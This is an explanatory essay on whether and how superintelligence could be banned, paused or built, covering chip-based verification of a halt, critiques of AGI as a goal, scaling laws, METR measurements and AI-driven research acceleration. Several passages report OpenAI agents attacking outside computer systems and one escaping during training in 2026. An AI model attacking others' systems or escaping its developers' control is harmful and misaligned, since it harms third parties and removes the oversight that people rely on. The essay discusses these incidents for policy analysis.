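The pause is much easier to apply because it depends on compute. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the bill's limit, and Astra almost certainly took more. OpenAI would have to stop developing models of that size, whatever anyone thought of their intelligence. In practice, the pause would restrict developers more than the permanent ban, which would mainly define what the department must never approve.

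### How inspectors could check a halt

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
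|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: America races for control | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: states slow each other by threatening attacks | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and the low risks in the top row depend on the halt working. They admit that the halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. They would keep it in place until researchers had "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

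The "Off Switch" is the set of laws, technical controls and institutions that would let states stop frontier AI development. Someone who doubts that a halt is necessary today could still want the option in case one becomes necessary later. Governments could also use it to stop terrorists from training a dangerous model.

Inspectors would concentrate on chips because a large training run needs so many of them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take 10,000 of them about a month:

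10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Eight of the same chips would need about 99 years. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest requiring anyone who owns more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 to accept international monitoring.

Governments would first have to find the chips. Few companies can make advanced ones, so governments could require the manufacturers to register each chip and its buyer, then send inspectors to count those already sold. A hidden data centre would also need power. Ten thousand H100s and their cooling use about 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes, and electricity companies would notice a customer of that size. Satellites can spot large cooling systems, although a state could hide some of them in a factory or underground.

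Inspectors would then have to check what known data centres were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. The owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun random parts of it on a computer they trusted to see whether the fingerprints matched.

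Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat everything. If an owner falsified 20 of 1,000 sections, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have a nearly 90 percent chance of finding at least one false section. The check works only if the chips record accurately, so engineers would have to make them hard to tamper with. Barnett and Scher still list the monitoring of known computers among about 400 questions that need research. Governments could begin registering chips fairly soon, but they couldn't yet verify a worldwide halt with much confidence.

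### Cheaper training

Any fixed limit on chips gets weaker as researchers find ways to train models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations using about 1/180 as many. The eight chips would then need around 200 days instead of 99 years.

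Supporters of a halt reply that governments could lower the limit over time. Researchers find many of the savings by running experiments on large numbers of chips, so a halt would also slow the savings. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI. Governments would then have to police ideas as well as data centres, and they could easily abuse the power to decide which mathematics people may publish.

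The calculation is also for models at about the level of GPT-4. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. It may be thousands of times more than GPT-4, which would give inspectors a wide margin, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the eventual minimum could be very low. Chip controls alone could probably sustain a halt for years, but not forever, so a permanent ban would eventually need much more intrusive enforcement than a temporary one.

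### Defection

If the United States stopped, other countries could carry on. Amodei gives this as a reason against a halt, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that a purely American policy might help competitors overseas. The Sanders bill is open to this objection because its pause would begin at once, while the international agreements would come later, if they came at all. Its supporters can reply that American companies do much of the most advanced work and that rivals would need time to catch up. That time would be useful only if diplomats used it to get a treaty.

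A treaty would be easier to keep if governments believed Yudkowsky and Soares. A president who expected a superintelligence to deliver world domination would be strongly tempted to cheat, but would see nothing to gain from cheating if he or she expected it to kill everyone, including its builders. Xi's call in November for AI to remain under human control suggests that the Chinese government takes some of the danger seriously, but neither it nor the United States has proposed a halt.

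Inspections matter most if governments disagree about the danger. Suppose a state secretly collects 100,000 H100s and starts a run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit Aguirre suggests for training. The run would take about 290 days. If inspectors discovered it after three months, other states would have more than six months to impose sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would have states bomb the data centre as a last resort. That threat might deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

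### Lost benefits

Sanders accepts that AI has value in science and health care. A ban on superintelligence would still allow many of the systems that provide this value. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the bill's limit for advanced AI. Scientists could build far larger specialised tools without reaching it.

General models help programmers, doctors and mathematicians, but the pause would stop developers from making even harmless improvements to the largest ones. Some people might die waiting for a treatment that a better model would have found sooner. The number depends on whether such treatments need superintelligence or just a good tool and more clinical trials, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

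Under the Statement's conditional ban, people would get the benefits of superintelligence later if scientists learned to build it safely and the public agreed. A permanent ban would deny people those benefits even if Yampolskiy turned out to be wrong about control. Congress could repeal the Sanders bill, but its sponsors haven't said what evidence would persuade them to support repeal.

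## The case that superintelligence is not a proper engineering goal

The sponsors of the Sanders bill had trouble defining superintelligence, and the companies trying to build it have the same trouble. Some critics conclude that developers should drop the goal and build AI for purposes that people can state and check. These critics don't necessarily want a ban, and several think that warnings about escaping machines rest on the same confusion as the companies' promises.

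### Testing a machine for everything

Gebru and Torres (2024), a computer scientist and a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A firm that makes software for finding tumours in chest X-rays can collect images from the kinds of scanners and patients it will be used with, count the tumours it misses, and tell hospitals not to use it on children if it was tested only on adults. The makers of a system meant for any task in any setting can't define those conditions, so they can't say which tests it would have to pass. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Gebru and Torres as concluding that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.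 They were writing about AGI, but their argument also applies to superintelligence, which is at least as broad.

The word "general" is also ambiguous. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) lists eight things AI researchers mean by it, including the number of tasks a system can do, its ability to learn new ones and its performance on data it did not see in training. A model can improve on one of these without improving on another.

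Gebru and Torres also trace the goal of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, through seven linked ideologies. That history might help explain why people pursue AGI, but a goal with a shameful history could still be well specified, so the argument about testing has to be judged separately.

One reply to this argument is that engineers already test some general-purpose machines. A chip maker can't try every program that customers will run, but it can check that the chip carries out each instruction correctly, because its designers specified what each instruction does. This method doesn't help much with AI, because nobody has written a comparable specification for a trained model.

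An AI system can be dangerous before people agree on whether it is superintelligent. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in July 2026 without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, describes AI abilities as "spiky", already superhuman in parts of mathematics but weak in some areas of common sense. He worries most about a system that combines persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. Developers can test for those three skills without deciding whether the system is superintelligent.

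This helps people who fear superintelligence more than people who want to build it. A fire brigade can respond to a chemical leak before anyone has identified the chemical, but a factory shouldn't sell a chemical it can't identify. Builders need to know what their product is supposed to do, and tests for known dangers can miss others. Some of the researchers most worried about advanced AI accept much of this. In the journal *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argued that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test.

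### Can a machine have twice as much intelligence?

Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, a tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence whether it is from $1 billion to $10 billion or from $10 billion to $100 billion. The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts.

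He borrows a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that amounts of a true quantity can be both ordered and added together. Length passes, because two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as one two-metre rod. IQ fails because a score shows how far someone is from a group's average, which is set at 100, and the scale has no zero. So a person who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70.

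Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Topaz, corundum and diamond rank 8, 9 and 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. Someone who knew only the ranks would wrongly think the two steps were equal. Wang's warning about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than people, which Common Dreams reported, has the same fault, since nobody has defined a unit of intelligence to multiply.

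Money can be added up, and OpenAI has used it as a measure. Its 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates, and that a company could earn $100 billion from a product nobody would call a mind.

Brock acknowledges one serious reply. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on quite different ones, and inferred that the tests drew on a common ability. If AI models show the same pattern, a general score may reflect something real. But it still wouldn't measure how much of that ability a model has, because Spearman worked from correlations, which would have been the same if every child's marks had doubled.

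Developers don't need a total, however. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to greatly exceed people in one domain after another, and some domains have good measures. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take about 91 percent of the points in a long series of games, so "far better than the world champion" has a fairly exact meaning. OpenAI's perplexity score also has a fairly exact meaning, as long as people treat it as a measure of how well a model predicts text.

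Brock's objection is still a good one against plans that need a way to weigh ability in one domain against ability in another. Suppose a new model gains 400 points at chess and gets slightly worse at planning a family holiday. Nobody can say how much intelligence it has gained overall, or whether it has gained any. A company can aim for superhuman results in many separate fields, but it can't use a formula to predict how much "more intelligence" a given sum of money will buy, because nobody has defined that quantity.

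### What a grand goal does to research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with how the goal affects the people who pursue it. They argue that talk of AGI worsens six traps for researchers. For example, people who use the same word assume that they share an aim when they don't. Vague aims also make weak science easier, because a researcher who hasn't said in advance what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress. Researchers can also settle on a goal because of money, fashion or luck. For years, the AI industry backed "expert systems", programs built from rules that specialists supplied, and neglected the neural networks on which today's models depend.

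They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and give other disciplines and the people whom AI affects a larger say. In practice, universities and companies would divide computing power more evenly among different approaches instead of using most of it for AGI. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

That suggestion is odd, because "benefiting human beings" is even vaguer than AGI. Altman and Amodei would both say that they share it.

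Their account of neural networks shows that a whole industry can back the wrong approach, which is a reason to fund several. But the researchers who kept working on neural networks had a broad ambition and few useful products, so a funder who insisted on a specific goal with a measurable result might have stopped them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider another reply: keep AGI as the goal but define it better. Other researchers have proposed levels of AGI, like the levels of automation for self-driving cars, each with particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that this might avoid some of the traps. They reject it partly because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many visions, and partly because the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it.

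The paper supports its case with examples but doesn't measure how much good research the pursuit of AGI has displaced. It gives funders a strong reason to keep some money for other approaches. Whether they should stop funding AGI research altogether depends on both what that research has produced and how clear the goal was at the start.

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) extends the complaint to governments and argues that both panic about rogue minds and utopian promises misdirect law and policy. This is fair when a politician renames ordinary software "super intelligence", but less fair to security staff trying to stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers, who would have the same work if nobody had ever used the word.

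### Slow adoption under human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the companies misunderstand how technology changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, since both transformed societies over decades while people remained in charge. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

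They separate inventing a new method from turning it into products, and both from the decision of people and firms to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A better language model may arrive in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to connect it to patient records, train staff, satisfy regulators and find out whether patients do better. Prospect reports two of their examples. AI systems for predicting sepsis often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because drivers meet so many unusual situations.

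In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that both benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Governments and companies therefore have many chances to shape the results. That would remain true even if AI improved itself, because many of the limits on its power, such as needing a bank's permission to move money, lie outside the machine.

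Events in 2026 have supported part of this. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Dean Ball of OpenAI says he occasionally meets very large American companies that use no AI coding agents. Ramez Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI has performed worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than influential forecasts predicted.

The claim that risk begins with deployment has held up less well. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked outside systems in July and still training the one that escaped in September. Neither incident required a hospital or bank to adopt the technology first. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a company's own use of its models as deployment, but then there would be very few steps between ability and harm in the laboratories with the most capable models. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by researchers at the AI Futures Project,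 disputes their thesis more broadly, including its claims that adoption will be slow and that people can rely on control without alignment.

Narayanan has since qualified his argument. After Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 showing how much of its own research AI had automated, he wrote that even complete automation of tasks would not suddenly change most office jobs. People would do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and would keep control by doing it. He pointed to software companies that still need engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code. But he added that full recursive self-improvement could break human control. He thinks governments could regulate that process more easily than superintelligence or the amount of compute, a position close to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period.

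In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a research organisation, to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that AI could transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They want alignment to be one defence among many, and they call for more work on resilience so that hospitals or power companies, for instance, can recover when something goes wrong.

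Their evidence is mostly about speed. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view about AI's direction with a view about how fast and how far it will go. If most companies take 20 years to adopt AI, governments have more time to prepare. But slow adoption wouldn't show that developers can't build a machine far more capable than people, or that such a machine would be safe in the laboratory where they built it.

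### Aiming AI at a named disease

Critics of superintelligence as a goal usually want AI aimed at particular problems. In November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an American think tank, proposed in Townhall that each frontier developer use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40 percent to run deployed models. He also wants the government's Genesis Mission to focus on curing cancer before Trump's term ends.

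Under Thayer's rule, a developer that uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers would have to use 75,000 for that purpose, leaving 25,000 for training and research instead of 60,000. That is a large cut, but the developer could get back to 60,000 by expanding to 240,000 chips. The rule would also make safety research compete with training for the remaining quarter. And an outside customer could be another AI company, which might use the service to build a better model.

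Thayer would have the evaluators inside each company check compliance. They would need to see how the company used its chips, but Mowshowitz reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet given evaluators all the access it promised.

One clear advantage of a named disease over superintelligence as a goal is that doctors can test whether patients live longer. But "cancer" covers many diseases, so a project would still have to choose among them. The deadline is also doubtful. Thayer thinks that a lack of computing power may now hold back medical discovery more than a lack of ideas. Even if he is right, new drugs usually need years of trials in patients, which is the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

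Whether this approach avoids general capability depends on the problem. AlphaFold could be built as a narrow tool because its one task has plenty of data and a clear right answer. But Thayer's own evidence that AI can deliver results comes from unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic that have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

Work on the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is a good example of how a highly specific problem can be approached with one of the most general tools available. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in November that he had found a proof while working with Claude, a model that also writes software and answers letters. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. A few days later, Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, treated the hypothesis as proved and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the version of the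 proof written for computer checking from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A cancer project would probably need both kinds. A narrow tool could predict which molecules stick to a tumour protein, while a general model could read the literature, suggest an experiment and work out why it failed. Each improvement to the general model would help with cancer, but also with hacking or building the next model. A government could offer a prize for a drug that extends the lives of pancreatic cancer patients by a year. But unless the rules limited which models researchers could use, a company could try to win the prize by building a superintelligence.

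## Is building superintelligence an engineering problem yet?

Even with a testable definition of superintelligence and unlimited money, the chance of building it on schedule would depend on whether researchers already know roughly how. If they still need a scientific discovery, spending more on chips and salaries can't guarantee it by a given date.

Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) proposes a way to tell when AGI is "a 'Manhattan Project' away". A technology reaches that stage, which they call the runway, when the key theory is in place and a huge increase in money and organisation could finish the work within a few years. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935. Scientists did not discover fission until 1938. By 1942 they had divided the problem into parts,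 such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, and money could speed up the work on each part.

Levin and Maas saw three possibilities for AGI. Researchers might need more basic science to reach a runway, they might already be on one, or there might never be one because a single cheap discovery would suddenly turn existing systems into AGI. In 2020 they thought the first was the most likely. Their test is for AGI, so passing it would not prove that superintelligence is also an engineering problem, although they expect AGI to be superhuman in many areas from the start.

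### Six signs of a runway

Levin and Maas suggest looking for six signs:

- researchers can divide the problem into parts that would together produce AGI;
- they know how performance depends on compute, data and training time;
- progress depends more on things money can buy than on individual insight;
- several approaches to each obstacle can go ahead at the same time;
- experiments give quick results;
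- companies and governments act as if the goal is within reach.

The behaviour of companies has changed most since 2020. Levin and Maas put the cost of a sprint at about $80 billion a year, equivalent to the share of the American economy that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme took at their peak, and thought only a few rich states could afford it. Fortune reported in July that Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, though not all of it is for AI. Spending on this scale shows that investors think the goal is close, but they could be wrong. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year pursuing what people would now call AGI, with only a primitive idea of what it would take.

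Money also buys more research labour than it used to. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on how its staff use AI. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute.

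Companies try many ideas at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. However, most frontier models share one basic design, a large neural network that learns to predict text and then practises tasks by trial and error. If that design has a fundamental limit, running more variations on it will not help much. Experiments give quick results in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but a researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for months whether the choice was good.

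The companies are weakest at dividing the problem into parts. OpenAI's best-known milestone is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would help work out the remaining steps because they are not yet known.

### What ten times more compute buys

Researchers do have a formula for how performance depends on compute, but only for one narrow kind of performance. It predicts a model's loss, the logarithmic version of the perplexity score that Pachocki wants to use as a limit. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version, called Chinchilla, in 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues still treat it as the basic model. If a developer divides its compute well between a larger model and more text, the formula simplifies to

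L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect reader can't be sure whether a character in a novel will arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday. Researchers find a and b by fitting the formula to experiments. In the Chinchilla results, E is about 1.7 and b works out to roughly 0.15.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which is 0.3 above the floor. Ten times more compute multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the gap shrinks to 0.21 and the loss falls to 1.91. Another tenfold increase brings the loss down to 1.85. The developer paid ten times as much for the second improvement and got about two-thirds as much from it. Halving the gap takes about 100 times more compute. (These losses are for general text, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's scores on its own code.)

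Better algorithms have a similar effect to more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A developer can therefore estimate the loss before paying for a training run, but can't use the formula to predict which abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's graph of its models' scores that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. A bridge engineer in the same position would know how much steel the budget could buy, but not which vehicles could cross the bridge. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores explains the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

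The link to ability is clearer for an average over many tests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times more compute adds about 15 points to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But a developer can't tell from an average whether the next model will be able to design an experiment.

The Chinchilla formula also covers only pretraining. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Companies have kept most of the scaling laws for this stage private, so they may be able to predict more than outsiders can check.

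### Longer tasks and tests that run out

METR, the evaluation group, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. It times people on each task, has models try the same tasks, and fits a curve to find each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completed 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks would have a time horizon of four hours.

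*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's results from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, so it could not tell how much further their abilities went. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy".

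METR added longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to about ten working weeks by late 2027.

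The models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning can improve a model quickly when a computer can mark its answers, but it is much harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

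OpenAI's agents look less capable in ordinary work at the company than METR's trend suggests. In October they completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, and 35 percent of four- to eight-hour tasks. Both figures had at least doubled since March, from 23 and 13 percent. On METR's definition, the October results give a horizon of less than four hours, compared with about 40 in METR's tests. Naam points out that at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

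Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR's original tasks rarely punished mistakes and never required an agent to work with others, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models.

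Other tests have also become too easy. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored under 1 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the lower score came from a neutral harness and the higher one from a harness that rival developers can't use. The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher one better shows what Astra can do with software designed for it. Either score is a very large improvement in six months, although ARC Prize says that closed puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

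Scores also rose sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the set, so early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new version, and Epoch declared the test saturated in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. These results show that systems trained to predict text can do serious mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about how well such systems do work that no computer can mark.

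### Can AI find the missing steps?

If AI can do AI research, developers may not need to know every step to superintelligence before they start. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Its October figures suggest that the system still needs a lot of help.

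Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Both agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

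Most of the agents' mistakes were errors of judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, but responded to serious criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

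Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. The models are no longer the newest, but METR's November results point to the same weakness in later ones.

AI can still speed up research that people direct. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, with access to internal test scores and interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. By a simple calculation, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

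Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which staff said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, because a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

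Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit steady growth with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. That explanation no longer works once the newer internal models are included.

Anthropic has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, by which point it plans to have much stronger protection against theft and much closer monitoring of its own AI development, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August the company said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that its July models already had, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating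 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He stressed that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### A faster pace or a runaway loop?

AI could double the speed of research without starting the runaway growth that Good predicted. Cunningham and colleagues look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more researchers or chips. They multiply three numbers:

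loop strength = return on research × research boost per point of ability × points gained from better algorithms

If the result is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return on research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last number, the gain in ability from more efficient algorithms, is about 6.5 on Epoch's index, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point of ability would therefore have to make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has made research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared.

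That gives a loop strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.585, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before. A human discovery worth 10 points would eventually produce a total gain of about 24 points. A speed-up like the one METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. Because progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, a graph of test scores alone can't establish whether improvements are compounding.

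Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate very rough, and published it in September, before METR reported on Anthropic. They also say that the boost from AI has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining fairly soon. Even then, the loop might not last. If a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at running a company or planning a medical trial.

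METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding. By late November Anthropic had warned that it was very close to being capable of recursive self-improvement, according to a TechCrunch headline listed in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the data Cunningham and colleagues ask for, such as how much compute they devote to AI researchers and what share of technical advances AI produces.

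### Why forecasters disagree

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction, when AGI would arrive. Assuming it comes before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, published in April 2025, AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put events several months ahead of that scenario, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement.

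Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every job that is mainly non-physical, so one lasting weakness could delay it for decades. The AI Futures Project pays most attention to coding and AI research, and expects machines that are good at those to solve the rest. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts of fast progress depend heavily on the assumption that success at checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, and METR's judgement tests do not yet support that assumption.

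Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the industry has chosen the wrong design. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He wants machines to learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. If he is right, spending more on language models would be like increasing a nuclear budget in 1932, six years before fission was discovered. The results in mathematics show that these models can go much further than many critics expected, but a machine could prove theorems and still lack the understanding of the physical world that LeCun thinks is necessary.

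### What would show that a discovery is missing

If AI kept improving at checkable work for years but stayed poor at judgement, that would be better evidence that building superintelligence is not yet an engineering problem than a slowdown or one more failed test. A shortage of chips or a new law could also cause a slowdown, and the next model might pass the test.

Researchers could test this by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment every six months, with the newest models and perhaps 20 unpublished papers instead of two. If METR's trend holds until the end of 2028, agents could by then finish checkable tasks that take a person more than two working years. Even then, the original researchers might still reject almost every paper, and METR's staff might still find no use for the tests that AI designed.

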